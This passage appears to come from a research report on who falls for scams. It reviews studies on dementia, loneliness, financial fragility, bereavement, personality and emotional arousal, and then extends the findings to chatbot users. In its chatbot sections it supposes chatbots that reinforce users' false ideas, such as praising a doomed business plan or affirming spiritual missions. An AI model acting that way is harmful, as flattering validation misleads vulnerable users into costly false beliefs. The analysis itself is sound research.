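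News reports gave the size of the link between low scam awareness and dementia in different ways. 2 Minute Medicine's *Poor scam awareness may be associated with increased risk of dementia* (2019) reports a hazard ratio of 1.56 (95% interval 1.21 to 2.01) for each extra point on the scale, where a higher score means lower awareness. A hazard ratio compares how fast new cases appear in two groups. Rush University's "twice the risk" compares people with low and high awareness. At 1.56 per point, a gap of about a point and a half corresponds to twice the risk. For mild cognitive impairment, Lincoln Daily News (2019) reports an increase of 47%.

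This is better evidence about dementia than about fraud, because the study followed people until they became ill, not until they were defrauded. The questionnaire also gives credit for recognising that older people are vulnerable to fraud, so a participant who agreed with Ross would presumably score as less aware.

Yu and colleagues ran a test much closer to a real scam. In late 2021 they contacted 644 Rush project participants, average age 85.6, by post, email and phone, posing as an invented government agency called the "US Retirement Protection Task Force". A caller warned of suspicious activity on the person's Social Security and Medicare file and asked for personal information. Participants didn't know it was a test. Most (68.5%) neither answered nor called back, 15.1% spoke to the caller but were sceptical, and 16.4% went along with it. Nearly three quarters of this last group gave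 personal information.

Age made no difference: the average was between 85 and 87 in all three groups. Dementia did seem to matter, but in two opposite ways, as the paper's figures show once they are split by diagnosis:

| | With dementia (82 people) | Without dementia (562 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered or called back | 19 (23%) | 184 (33%) |
| Went along with it, of those who answered or called | 15 (79%) | 91 (49%) |
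| Went along with it, of the whole group | 18% | 16% |

People with dementia were much more likely to go along with the caller once they were talking, with an odds ratio of about 3.8, but they were less likely to pick up the phone, so the overall rates were almost the same. A survey that counted only victims would have missed this difference. Because the key group had only 19 people, the true odds ratio could be from about 1.2 to 12, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

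When Yu and colleagues excluded people with dementia, differences in cognition between the three groups were no longer statistically significant. Ordinary variation in mental sharpness among people in their eighties may not matter much for a scam like this one. Most participants were white and well educated, and the study had no younger comparison group.

The evidence in the Japanese study is weaker than its title suggests. Ueno and colleagues compared 50 older adults who had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia with 51 who had no cognitive decline. Participants rated themselves on statements such as "I am interested in tempting offers". On the final 0-to-18 scale, the group with decline averaged 4.92 and the other group 4.62, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56).

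The claim about mild decline rests on a fairly strong relationship within the group that had it, where people with better cognition rated themselves as more vulnerable (β = −0.46, on a test where high scores mean worse cognition). Ueno and colleagues infer that mild decline raises vulnerability, while worse decline lowers it because the person can no longer follow the scam. That may be true, and it would fit the unanswered phones in Chicago. But if mild decline raised vulnerability above normal, one would expect some sign of it in the comparison with healthy people. People with worse decline may also just have been less aware of their own weaknesses.

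Ueno and colleagues also dropped three of their nine questions because the answers didn't fit with the rest. One asked whether the person picks up the phone as soon as it rings. Apparently people who rush to the phone aren't especially likely to be tempted or intimidated once they answer it, which is another reason to treat exposure and susceptibility separately.

Other results are mixed. Beach and colleagues asked participants to rate the credibility of six scam pitches, and found that those with poorer memory, reasoning and processing speed were more vulnerable. Their preliminary results cover about 500 people with an average age of 73.6, including many African-American and Hispanic participants, who are largely missing from the Rush research. They report which factors were associated with vulnerability but not how strongly. *Practical judgment in aging*, a 2026 study of 93 older adults,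 found no difference between unimpaired people and people with mild cognitive impairment on what is probably the Susceptibility to Scams Scale. Each group had 30 people, so the study could have detected only a large difference.

Dementia therefore probably raises susceptibility a lot. Mild impairment may raise it somewhat, but the evidence is too inconsistent to estimate how much.

### How both findings can hold

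Suppose that 10% of older people have serious cognitive decline and lose money to 24% of the scams they meet. The other 90% are experienced and careful, and lose money to 6%. Younger people lose money to 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the averages work:

0.10 × 24% + 0.90 × 6% = 7.8%

Older people as a group are then less susceptible than younger people, even though one in ten of them is more than twice as susceptible as a typical young person. If older people also meet fewer scams, as they seem to online, the gap in victimisation will be wider than the gap in susceptibility. A survey that leaves out people with cognitive decline would underestimate older people's susceptibility, putting it at 6%.

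Of the factors that may protect older people, different exposure has the best support, from the European survey. Caution has some support, from the experiment by Nolte and colleagues. The role of experience is mostly conjecture. Ross, Grossmann and Schryer suggest that psychologists may have underestimated it, but it's hard to test because people who have had decades to learn about scams also differ from the young in income, habits and how they spend their time.

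### What to expect among chatbot users

If this is right, cognitive decline should predict who is misled by a chatbot better than age does. In the experiments, age by itself made little difference when people faced the same scam, and it isn't obvious why age would matter more if a chatbot made the same claim.

Criminals who use chatbots are mostly running the same scams as before, so the existing age pattern should carry over. It seems to have so far. PureSource News reports that older adults accounted for $352 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025. That is 39%, close to their 37% share of all losses. The comparison is rough because victims often can't tell whether the scammer used AI.

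A chatbot instructed to persuade might even have less success with older users. Yang and colleagues cite research suggesting that older adults are more resistant to persuasion and more sensitive to risk.

That protection may not extend to an ordinary chatbot that reinforces a user's own idea, because there is no salesman to resist. Memory and reasoning seem more relevant there. Someone with a poor memory may forget that the chatbot raised a doubt last week, or that the idea was originally their own, and then take the chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation. Nobody in the fraud literature has tested this. The nearest evidence is about false news. *Are older adults more vulnerable to scams?*, published in The Conversation, reports that among people of about 70 and over, declining analytical thinking is associated with a reduced ability to spot false stories.

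Shang and colleagues cite research showing that older adults use technology less and feel less comfortable with it, and this is probably true of chatbots too. Most of the people harmed by long chatbot conversations may therefore be young or middle-aged, even if older users are just as easily misled per hour of use.

Serious cognitive decline probably reduces chatbot use too, much as dementia was associated with fewer answered calls in Chicago. The concern is then people impaired enough to lose track of an argument but not enough to stop using chatbots. They are probably a small share of users. If 2% of users had some decline and faced three times the usual risk (again, invented figures), they would still make up only about 6% of the people misled.

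## Weighing loneliness, money trouble and life events

Far more people are lonely or short of money than have serious cognitive decline, so loneliness and money trouble could matter more overall even if each raises the risk only moderately. If 30% of chatbot users were lonely and were one and a half times as likely to be misled as other users (invented figures), they would make up about 39% of the people misled.

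Loneliness predicts falling victim to most kinds of scam, though researchers have usually measured it after the fraud. Money trouble mostly predicts losses to scams that offer money or work.

### The survey of mail-scam victims

The most detailed figures come from DeLiema and colleagues' survey of households that had responded to mail scams. The researchers identified the households from machine-read return addresses on envelopes that postal inspectors had intercepted on their way to fraudsters. They wrote to 4,081 of these households, enclosing a visible $2 bill, and 23% completed the questionnaire. The main analysis covers the 823 respondents aged 60 and over, whose average age was almost 78.

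Respondents reported how often in the past year they had paid, invested or donated in response to five types of fraud:

- prizes, grants and inheritances (51% had paid at least once)
- products and services (44%)
- investments (32%)
- charities (21%)
- someone posing as a romantic partner, friend or relative (12%)

The researchers counted at most ten incidents of each type, so totals could range from 0 to 50, and the average was 7.6. About a third of respondents reported no fraud, although somebody at their address had posted money to a fraudster. Some may not have realised they had been defrauded, or not wanted to admit it, and in other cases someone else in the household may have sent the money.

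The table shows how each factor multiplies the expected number of incidents when the others stay the same:

| Factor | Multiplier | 95% interval | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness | 1.46 | 1.28–1.67 | One point lower on a scale of 1 to 3 |
| Risky routines, such as entering prize draws | 1.44 | 1.26–1.65 | One point lower on a scale of 1 to 4 |
| Buying both lottery tickets and scratch cards | 1.50 | 1.23–1.82 | Buying neither |
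| Unable to raise $2,000 in an emergency | 1.30 | 1.05–1.61 | Able to raise it |
| Willingness to take risks with money | 1.14 | 1.07–1.22 | One point lower on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Household income under $50,000 | 0.87 | 0.68–1.11 | $50,000 or more |
| Living with others | 1.02 | 0.82–1.26 | Living alone |
| Contact with friends and family | 0.94 | 0.85–1.03 | One point lower on a scale of 1 to 4 |

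The scales differ in length, so the per-point ratios make some factors look weaker than they are. The loneliest respondents were two points above the least lonely, so the model predicts about 2.1 times as many incidents for them (1.46 × 1.46). The gap in appetite for risk is four points, which gives a ratio of about 1.7, higher than the 1.30 for being unable to raise $2,000.

These multipliers are approximate because the researchers took logarithms of the incident counts, which requires adjusting any counts of zero. Together, the factors explain 23% of the variation between respondents, so the model leaves unexplained most of the difference between someone defrauded twice a year and someone defrauded twenty times.

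Only 12% of respondents reported a romance or imposter scam, so loneliness seems to matter well beyond scams that offer company. DeLiema and colleagues point out that fraudsters selling prizes and investments also make their targets feel special and needed.

In a February 2025 brief for the FINRA Foundation, DeLiema and colleagues counted how many of the five types of fraud each person had fallen for, rather than the number of incidents, and included respondents under 60. Loneliness, money trouble and appetite for risk were again associated with more fraud, and living alone again made no difference. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the data come from the same survey. The result for age did change. Older respondents reported more types of fraud, whereas age had made no difference to the number of incidents among the over-60s.

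### Which scams each factor predicts

The mail survey adds all five types together, so it can't show whether lonely people and poor people fall for the same scams. DeLiema, Li and Mottola (2023), in *Correlates of responding to and becoming victimized by fraud*, separated the types using 1,375 people who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau. The data seem to come from the *Exposed to Scams* survey. Their summary for the FINRA Foundation, DeLiema, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Does One Size Fit All?*, gives the main results:

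| | Offers of money, work or romance | Threats | Fake goods and services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lonely | Replied more | Replied more and lost money more | Lost money more |
| Unable to raise $2,000 | Lost money more | Replied less | – |
| Higher income | Lost money more | – | – |
| Married | Lost money less | – | – |
| Lost money to an earlier scam | Replied more | – | – |
| Had nobody to discuss it with | – | Lost money more | Lost money more |
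| Chose not to discuss it | Lost money more | – | – |

A dash means they reported no clear link, which is weak evidence that none exists. Only 307 people in the sample had lost money, and splitting them by type of scam leaves small groups. Only six had lost money to phishing, too few to analyse those losses.

Loneliness is the only one of these factors that appears in all three columns, and the steps it affects differ between offers and threats. Lonely people were more likely to reply to an attractive offer but no more likely to lose money to it. DeLiema and colleagues suggest that isolation may lead people to answer such an offer but have little effect on whether they pay. With threats, lonely people were more likely both to reply and to pay, perhaps because a frightened person with nobody to ring has only the caller's account of the danger.

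### Being lonely and being alone

The mail survey measured loneliness by asking how often people felt left out, lacked companionship or felt isolated. These answers don't show whether someone lives alone.

*Who Is Next?*, a study of Japanese fraud victims, found that victims of fake billing, loan-guarantee and refund fraud tended to live with family, and that a sense of loneliness was among the factors most consistently linked to fraud. A visitor who checked only whether an older person lived alone would have missed many of these victims.

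The quality of relationships may explain the difference. Han (2024), in *Financial Exploitation Vulnerability in Older Age*, studied 115 older adults without significant cognitive impairment and found that those with deeper relationships were less financially vulnerable, but the breadth of those relationships made no difference. Weissberger (2024), in *Age Modifies the Interactive Effect of Loneliness and Social Support*, surveyed 342 older Israelis and found a weaker link between loneliness and vulnerability among people who felt well supported.

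Neither study counted actual frauds. Weissberger used the Financial Exploitation Vulnerability Scale, whose short form includes a question about how often people wish they had someone to talk to about financial decisions. Lonely people will probably say they often do, so they may score as vulnerable partly because the question measures something close to loneliness.

Living alone could still make people more vulnerable to fraud by making them lonely. The figure of 1.02 for living with others doesn't capture that effect because it compares people who are equally lonely. It shows only that living alone adds little risk beyond any loneliness it causes. The FINRA Foundation brief recommends community activities for lonely people even though social contact didn't predict less fraud, and that advice makes sense if the activities reduce loneliness.

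Respondents who often asked people they trusted about financial decisions were no less likely to be defrauded than others, and slightly more likely (a multiplier of 1.14) when the researchers left out incomplete questionnaires. People may ask for advice because they are already in trouble, or may hear about a bad investment from a trusted friend. Scammers also tell their targets to keep the deal secret, so people who usually ask for advice might not mention the fraudulent payment.

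The Better Business Bureau data support this last explanation. People who had nobody to discuss the scam with, or chose not to, lost money more often, and losses to fake goods and services were less common when someone else tried to intervene. Talking about the particular offer seems to protect people more than regular contact does. However, the data rely on what victims and non-victims remember, and people who escaped a scam may be more likely to credit a friend's warning.

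### Low income, fragility and appetite for risk

"Money trouble" can mean a low income or financial fragility, which is being unable to meet an unexpected expense or reliably cover ordinary bills. A retired couple with a small pension and some savings may have a low income but be financially secure. Both of DeLiema's surveys measured fragility by asking whether people could find $2,000 within about a month, and 36% of the mail-scam respondents thought they couldn't. Appetite for risk is a separate trait, a willingness to gamble money for a larger return, and people with plenty of money can have it.

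Low income on its own is a poor predictor of fraud victimization. It made no clear difference in the mail survey, and people with higher incomes lost money more often to attractive offers in the Better Business Bureau sample. Leguizamon and colleagues found no link between household income in 2018 and fraud reported in 2022. Their odds ratio of 1.00 appears to be per dollar of income, so it would round to 1.00 even if income mattered, but the p-value of 0.78 also gives no sign of an effect. With only 19 frauds, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

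Some research does link poverty to financial exploitation. Yang, Hackett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological, social, and health-related factors predict risk for financial exploitation*, surveyed 1,918 Americans across three studies and found the highest risk among people with low socioeconomic status who also had trouble managing their emotions. But their main questionnaire covers theft, coercion and abuse of trust as well as scams, and they cite an estimate that friends and family commit about a third of financial exploitation. Theft by a relative doesn't involve persuasion, so this result is weak evidence about who believes a false story.

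Fragility is more clearly connected to persuasion because it gives people a reason to want the story to be true. Chanenson, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately*, analysed 405 Reddit posts from people seeking help with 12 types of scam. The title paraphrases a poster who sent personal details to an unfamiliar email address after a supposed recruiter got in touch. The poster had noticed something was wrong but went ahead because the pay was good.

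Other posters faced the same pressure. A new freelancer finished a transcription project and was told to pay $150 in tax before receiving $1,600. A stranger offered to put $1,200 towards another poster's medical bills in return for a $30 transfer fee. These people had doubts, but to them a missed job or unpaid bill could cost more than a small fee. Warning them that the offer looks suspicious may not help much, since many already suspected it.

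Chanenson and colleagues can't show how common any of this is. They chose posts to cover a range of scams, and they have no comparison group of people who saw the same offers and ignored them. The posts are better evidence of why a desperate person might reply than of how much desperation raises the risk.

Victims of investment scams are a different group, and they must have money to invest. *Who Is Next?* cites earlier research in which victims of investment fraud were more financially literate than average, while lottery-fraud victims were less so. In the Japanese data, people with less financial knowledge were more likely to fall for fake-bill and loan-guarantee scams. DeLiema and colleagues cite another study in which investment-fraud victims traded shares more often than ordinary investors and bought more investments through cold calls, television adverts and "free lunch" seminars.

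This may explain an odd result in the Better Business Bureau analysis, where both high earners and financially fragile people lost money more often to attractive offers. That category includes investment scams, fake jobs, government grants, advance-fee loans and debt consolidation. Perhaps high earners lost money to the investments and fragile people to the jobs and loans. Or some victims may have been both, with good salaries and large debts. The published summary doesn't show which explanation is right.

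However, fragile people were less likely to reply to threats. Someone who can't pay has little reason to call back about an unpaid tax bill, and may be used to ignoring debt collectors. But Chanenson and colleagues found that people with old debts struggled to tell a phantom debt from a real one. Both findings could be true, because the second comes from Reddit posts, and people who ignore debt letters don't post questions about them.

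### Bereavement, divorce and job loss

Loneliness and fragility can change quickly, so a person's risk may depend on what happened to them recently. The Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms* quotes a commentary by Jacob Stanley and David Smith, who argue for studying scams as they happen and moving beyond fixed profiles of people at risk.

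A Chinese study, *The role of social-psychological factors of victimity on victimization of online fraud*, found that negative life events predicted victimisation and offers several explanations. People may lose social support and outside activities after such an event, and so spend more time online. Divorce or unemployment also gives them a reason to look for friends, a job or a loan, all of which scammers advertise. These two explanations are largely about exposure. Someone newly divorced could be as hard to fool as before and still lose money because they encounter more scams.

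Job loss fits this account well. People looking for work have to answer strangers and send personal details to companies they have never heard of, which would be careless in other circumstances. They can't simply follow the usual advice to ignore unexpected messages.

The evidence on bereavement is thinner and comes mostly from individual cases. Chanenson and colleagues quote a woman whose abusive husband had died after 30 years of marriage. She was alone and needed a car, and a man she met at a dealership took tens of thousands of dollars from her for "investments". In another post, a recently widowed woman was sending money to a religious group and to a group that claimed she was sponsoring a poor family overseas.

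A third of the mail-scam respondents were widowed, which isn't surprising given their average age of almost 78. Being married made no difference in that survey, but married people in the Better Business Bureau sample lost money less often to attractive offers. Marital status is a crude measure because it groups people widowed two months ago with people widowed twenty years ago. Researchers would need the dates of both the death and the fraud to test whether bereavement raises risk.

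### Why past victims are defrauded again

The postal inspectors' first list had 16,903 usable addresses, but removing duplicates left only 2,857. That is an average of about six intercepted envelopes per household over roughly a year and a half, not counting any payments the inspectors didn't catch.

Repeat victimisation on this scale can occur even if one fraud doesn't lead to another. Suppose 10% of people have a 30% chance of being defrauded each year and everyone else has a 2% chance, whether or not they have been defrauded before. Overall, 4.8% of people become victims in a year. Among last year's victims, the rate this year would be about 19.5%, roughly four times the overall rate, because most of them belong to the high-risk group.

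Being defrauded once probably does raise a person's risk of being targeted again, because criminals learn who will pay. Oluwasanya (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Enabled deception vulnerability amongst Sub-Saharan-Africa migrants*, cites an older argument that fraudsters put out bait and use the replies to judge whom to pursue. A victim's name and address are therefore worth keeping or selling. Some criminals target previous victims by offering to recover their lost money for a fee. Chanenson and colleagues took particular care with posts mentioning recovery services, in case scammers had written them.

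Everyone in the Better Business Bureau sample had encountered a scam, yet people who had lost money before were still more likely to reply to an attractive offer, so more contact with scams can't be the whole explanation. Their experience apparently hadn't made them cautious enough to offset whatever drew them in the first time.

Chanenson and colleagues think an unmet need for belonging may be one such cause. In 51% of the posts they studied about romance scams, the target didn't accept that it was a scam, and the person asking for help was usually a relative or friend. One poster's father suspected all along that a younger woman was deceiving him, but carried on because there was a small chance the relationship was real. Stopping the payments would leave him as lonely as before and open to the next person who wrote to him. Denial is probably less common among victims overall than the 51%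 suggests, because relatives have most reason to ask for help when the victim won't listen.

### Does fraud cause the loneliness and poverty?

Most of these results come from surveys taken after people had lost money. *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, a review of 21 studies, describes shame, withdrawal and family conflict among victims, all of which could make a person lonely. The review includes a longitudinal survey of 21,803 people in China in which fraud predicted a later fall in trust towards other people.

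Fraud can also cause poverty. *Associations Between Financial Fraud Victimization and Depressive Symptoms, Loneliness, and Suicidality* (Lin, Hung and colleagues, 2026) cites research from England and Wales in which one in ten victims lost more than a year's household income.

Lin and colleagues' own survey illustrates the problem. They compared 839 Taiwanese people aged 18 to 25 who had lost money to fraud with 925 who hadn't. Victims averaged 6.8 on a loneliness scale from 3 to 12, against 5.9 for the others, so the link isn't confined to older people. But the survey asked about loneliness in the past month and fraud in the past five years, so the timing fits loneliness as a result of fraud better than as a cause. The gap also shrank to about 0.4 points after the researchers adjusted for sex, age, education, memory problems and poor impulse control.

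The most direct test of whether loneliness or financial vulnerability comes first is very small. Han, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Interpersonal Dysfunction Predicts Subsequent Financial Exploitation Vulnerability in Older Adults*, followed 26 adults aged 50 or over, with 13 follow-ups in six months. When a person became lonelier or less satisfied with their relationships than usual, their financial vulnerability score tended to be higher two weeks later (p = 0.007). Because the study compared people with their own usual level, fixed traits such as education can't explain this result.

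Higher vulnerability didn't clearly predict later loneliness, but with p = 0.10 and only 26 people, this is weak evidence that loneliness affects vulnerability and not the reverse. The study also measured vulnerability by questionnaire instead of recording actual frauds. If it used the same scale as Weissberger, that scale's overlap with loneliness could account for part of the result.

In 2018, Leguizamon and colleagues asked participants six questions about their awareness of their own finances and their psychological vulnerability over money, then recorded who reported a fraud in 2022. Each extra point on the 6-to-18 scale went with 1.62 times the odds of reporting a fraud (95% interval 1.25 to 2.15). The researchers excluded anyone defrauded before 2018, so earlier frauds can't explain the scores. Most people in the highest-scoring group still reported no fraud, but 12 of the 96 did,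 compared with 2 of the 103 in the lowest-scoring group. The questions also measure something broader than a shortage of cash, so this is only indirect evidence about financial fragility.

The Better Business Bureau analysis linked financial fragility with losses to attractive offers, but not with losses to threats or fake goods. If losing money had caused the fragility, it should have appeared among victims of all three. This suggests that need came first, unless attractive offers also took much larger sums. Loneliness was linked with replying to attractive offers, whether or not the person lost money. If shame over a loss had caused the loneliness, it should have been most common among people who had paid.

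Loneliness therefore probably makes people more likely to engage with scams, though the 1.46 figure from the mail survey probably includes some loneliness that fraud caused. The evidence that fragility is a cause comes more from the pattern across scams than from any study that followed people over time.

### What to expect among chatbot users

When criminals use chatbots, the same groups should be vulnerable to the same types of scam as before. Automated job and loan offers would be a greater risk to financially fragile people, automated investment schemes to people with savings, and most types of automated scam to lonely people.

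When a chatbot is instructed to persuade, money trouble should make users easier to persuade only if the belief promises money or work. A tenant who is short of money might readily believe that a paid course in online trading will clear their debts, or that rent caps will lower their rent. Loneliness could make users easier to persuade on any topic if the chatbot is friendly and they want to stay on good terms with it, but probably less in a five-minute exchange than over several weeks.

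As a risk factor, loneliness should carry over from fraud most strongly to ordinary chatbots that reinforce a user's belief. A lonely user may talk to the chatbot for longer, value its approval more and have nobody else to discuss the idea with. Whether heavy users are lonelier is a question for the chatbot studies. Researchers should ask how lonely users feel, since asking who they live with would miss lonely people who live with others, like the Japanese victims. They should also ask whether the user has discussed the particular idea with anyone, because general contact with friends and family did little to protect the mail-scam victims.

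Financial fragility should make people more prone to some beliefs but not others. Someone who has just lost their job has a strong motive to believe a chatbot that calls their business plan brilliant, and might spend their redundancy pay on it. The same person has no financial motive to believe that the chatbot is conscious or that they have a spiritual mission. If financially fragile users were just as prone to those beliefs, stress would be a more likely explanation than financial need.

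Life events should raise the risk for a limited time, by increasing both the hours people spend online and what they want from a conversation. Past victims should be in less danger from an ordinary chatbot than from scammers, because the chatbot doesn't sell their names. Any extra risk would have to come from needs or habits that remained after the first fraud.

People who had already heard of a specific scam were much less likely to fall for it, by up to 86% in the Better Business Bureau analysis. This protection may be largely missing for a user who develops a new theory with a chatbot. They can't have heard of that theory before, although they may have read about other people who were misled in the same way.

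## Weighing personality, thinking style and emotional state

Most people who are lonely or short of money never pay a scammer, so researchers have looked for differences in personality, thinking style and mood that might explain who does. Personality is a weak predictor. Mood may matter more, but the mood has usually passed by the time people fill in a questionnaire.

### StP-II, a questionnaire for persuadability

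In *We will make you like our research*, Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018) combined the traits that earlier research had linked to scams into one questionnaire, the second version of the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale (StP-II). They started with 138 questions from nine existing questionnaires and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to answer them. Almost half of the 779 usable responses came from people born in India.

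After dropping questions that didn't fit, the researchers used factor analysis to group questions that people tend to answer alike. They found the groups using 500 of the respondents and checked them on the other 279. The final scale has 54 questions in ten subscales, and a short version has 30.

They then tested StP-II on 6,609 readers of the BBC Future website. Readers reported which of ten scams they had come across in the past three years, how believable each had seemed, and whether they had replied or lost anything. The table gives the odds ratio for each extra point on a subscale; a ratio of 1 means no difference. Results in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level.

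| Subscale | What it covers | Found a scam believable | Replied | Lost something |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premeditation | Thinking about future consequences | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Consistency | Wanting to act in line with past choices | **1.07** | **1.06** | 1.02 |
| Sensation seeking | Wanting new and intense experiences | **1.14** | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Self-control | Resisting impulses | **1.23** | 1.02 | 1.00 |
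| Social influence | Going along with other people | **1.37** | **1.10** | 1.04 |
| Similarity | Avoiding what everyone else buys | **1.07** | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Risk preferences | Taking financial and ethical risks | 1.10 | **1.09** | 0.98 |
| Attitudes towards advertising | Thinking well of advertising | **1.07** | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Need for cognition | Enjoying effortful thinking | **1.15** | **1.08** | 1.08 |
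| Uniqueness | Making unusual choices as a consumer | **1.19** | **1.17** | **1.07** |

Premeditation, self-control and need for cognition appear to be scored in reverse, with higher scores for people who have less of them, so that a higher score should always mean greater susceptibility.

These effects are small. About 18% of the readers found at least one scam believable, and scoring one point higher on social influence, the strongest subscale, would raise that to about 24%. Modic and colleagues count three subscales as predicting losses, but two are significant only at the looser 10% level, and one of these, sensation seeking, is associated with losses in the opposite direction from the one expected.

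Their models accounted for roughly 10% of the variation in who found a scam believable, 7% in who replied and 31% in who lost something. The figure for losses is higher largely because that model includes whether people had replied. Those who had replied to a scammer had almost 12 times the odds of losing something, since losing money to a scammer usually requires answering first. The last column therefore shows only what each trait adds once replying is accounted for. But even on its own, a person's average StP-II score accounted for only about 1% of the variation in who had lost something.

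The readers chose to take part, 71% were men and 76% had a degree, so the scale might work better or worse among other people. They also had to recall how believable a scam had seemed, and someone who paid may remember it as more convincing than it was.

In their Light Blue Touchpaper blog post *We will make you like our research*, the scale's developers call premeditation the "strongest factor". In the paper, premeditation explains the most variation in how people answer the questionnaire, but it doesn't predict belief, replies or losses across scams as a whole. It did predict replies and losses in romance scams, but with ten scams and three outcomes to test, one or two such results would be expected by chance.

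Nothing in the Susceptibility to Persuasion-II scale (StP-II) is specific to fraud, so it is an obvious candidate for predicting who will be persuaded by a chatbot. Only experiments with chatbots can show whether it does predict this.

### Are victims too trusting?

In *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization*, Judges, Gallant and colleagues (2017) tested the common view that fraud victims trust people too much. They studied 151 older adults in southern Ontario with no diagnosis of cognitive impairment, 51 of whom said they had been defrauded. The researchers asked about memory, language and attention, gave a standard personality test, and asked how much participants trusted others in general and six particular groups, from family to strangers.

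| Measure | Gap between victims and non-victims, in standard deviations | Chance of a gap this large if there were no real difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-rated cognitive ability (victims lower) | 0.65 | 0.1% |
| Honesty-humility (victims lower) | 0.39 | 3% |
| Conscientiousness (victims lower) | about 0.36 | 4% |
| Trust in people generally | 0.26 | 13% |
| Agreeableness | 0.24 | 17% |
| Trust in the six groups | 0.16 | 37% |

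The paper gives the conscientiousness gap as 0.036, but its other figures imply that the decimal point is misplaced. Honesty-humility covers fairness, modesty and lack of greed. Judges et al. suggest that people who score low on it may see a chance to get ahead in a dubious scheme that would put others off.

Once the researchers considered cognition, honesty-humility and conscientiousness together, only self-rated cognition still predicted victimisation. Their odds ratio of 0.93 per point means that a 10-point drop in cognition goes with about double the odds of being a victim, although they write that it makes a person about 11 times more likely to be one. Even double may be too high, because people who have been fooled could well rate their own memory and attention more harshly afterwards.

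The study found no difference in trust, but it could easily have missed a modest one. With only 51 victims, each gap is uncertain by about a third of a standard deviation either way. Still, other research doesn't support the popular view either. Judges and colleagues cite a survey in which lottery-fraud victims trusted people less than the general public did.

For *Exposed to Scams*, a brief with the same title as the 2019 survey, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2025) asked 3,087 American adults how they see the world. People who deferred to authority or believed the world is fair were no more likely than others to have lost money to a scam in the past year. But 25% of those who most strongly saw the world as unfair had lost money, compared with 17% of those who saw it as least unfair. Adjusted for demographic differences, the figures were 21% and 14%.

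Being defrauded gives people good reason to think the world is unfair, as the brief acknowledges, and it can also make them less trusting. So these surveys don't rule out trust as a cause of victimization, but they give no grounds for identifying trusting people as likely victims.

Believing a particular message may matter more than trusting people in general. Shang and colleagues report that official names and logos make older adults more likely to comply with scams. *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation* describes an experiment in which younger and older adults judged whether emotional pleas were honest. Some of the pleas came from murderers who were lying. Older adults were more inclined to believe the pleas, and that inclination was associated with larger donations to the liars, though the two age groups gave similar amounts overall. It would therefore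 make more sense to ask whether users believe what a chatbot tells them than whether they trust strangers.

### Self-control, confidence and financial knowledge

Poor self-control probably matters somewhat, but the evidence doesn't make it a strong warning sign. In the BBC sample, people with poor self-control were more likely to find a scam believable, but hardly more likely to reply, and no more likely to lose anything once they had replied. Low conscientiousness, a related trait, was associated with victimisation in Ontario, but not after the researchers controlled for self-rated cognition. Some of the link between self-control and fraud could also come from exposure, because impulsive shoppers visit more shops, including fake ones.

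Financial knowledge has a more surprising relationship with fraud. The NASD Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006) compared 150 randomly chosen Americans over 45 with 165 people who had verifiably lost at least $1,000 to investment or lottery fraud. They all answered eight questions about finance, such as what happens to bond prices when interest rates rise. The average scores were:

- Investment-fraud victims: 58%
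- Non-victims who were probably active investors: 48%
- All non-victims: 41%
- Lottery-fraud victims: 32%

Investment victims tended to be richer and better educated than non-victims, which explains some of the gap in scores. Active investors are a fairer comparison, and the gap between them and the victims narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The scores show that many people who know about bonds get cheated anyway, but they don't establish that this knowledge makes people easier to cheat.

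The researchers offer three explanations. People may fail to use what they know, or they may know about investments but not about sales tactics. Or the con artist may praise the victim's expertise, making it embarrassing to ask a basic question. The last explanation fits the finding that investment victims were more likely than non-victims to say they relied on their own experience and knowledge when investing. *Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud* (Deliema, Shadel and colleagues, 2020), which surveyed 214 victims and 813 general investors, found that victims were also less likely to invest on the recommendation of someone they knew.

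That suggests overconfidence, but self-reliance isn't the same thing. To show overconfidence, researchers would have to compare how well people think they judge investments with how well they actually judge them. Another possible explanation is that victims make more investment decisions, which gives them more chances to make a bad one even if they aren't overconfident. In what appears to be the same survey, AARP found that 42% of victims made five or more investment decisions a year, compared with 11% of general investors.

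Knowledge does seem to help with other scams. According to FINRA, the US brokerage industry's regulator, people with low financial literacy were *more* likely to lose money in the 2019 survey, which covered all kinds of scams. The low scores of lottery victims also suggest this.

The 2006 study also casts doubt on surveys that identify victims by asking people whether they have been defrauded. Only 20% to 60% of these confirmed victims admitted it, depending on how the interviewer put the question. If self-reliant people are especially reluctant to admit it, such surveys will make self-reliance look safer than it is.

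Self-reliance seems most worrying when a chatbot reinforces the user's own idea. A person who trusts their own judgement and rarely consults anyone may treat the chatbot's agreement as a sufficient check. Some expertise could make this worse, because an amateur physicist can build a much more elaborate false theory than someone who knows no physics.

### Excitement and agitation

Emotional arousal is temporary, and researchers can create it in a laboratory. In *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2017) had 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40 play a rigged reaction game for money. Some lost a large sum early and then steadily won, to applause. Others won early and then steadily lost, to booing. A third group won or lost very little, in silence.

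After each of eight rounds, the players saw an advertisement that the FTC had found misleading, such as one that exaggerated how much fuel a car product would save. They rated how much they believed its claim and how likely they were to buy the product if cost didn't matter.

Excited and agitated players were more willing to buy than calm ones, but they didn't find the advertisements any more believable. The effect was about the same in younger and older adults. This suggests that a day's delay may help an excited or agitated person more than a warning that a claim is false.

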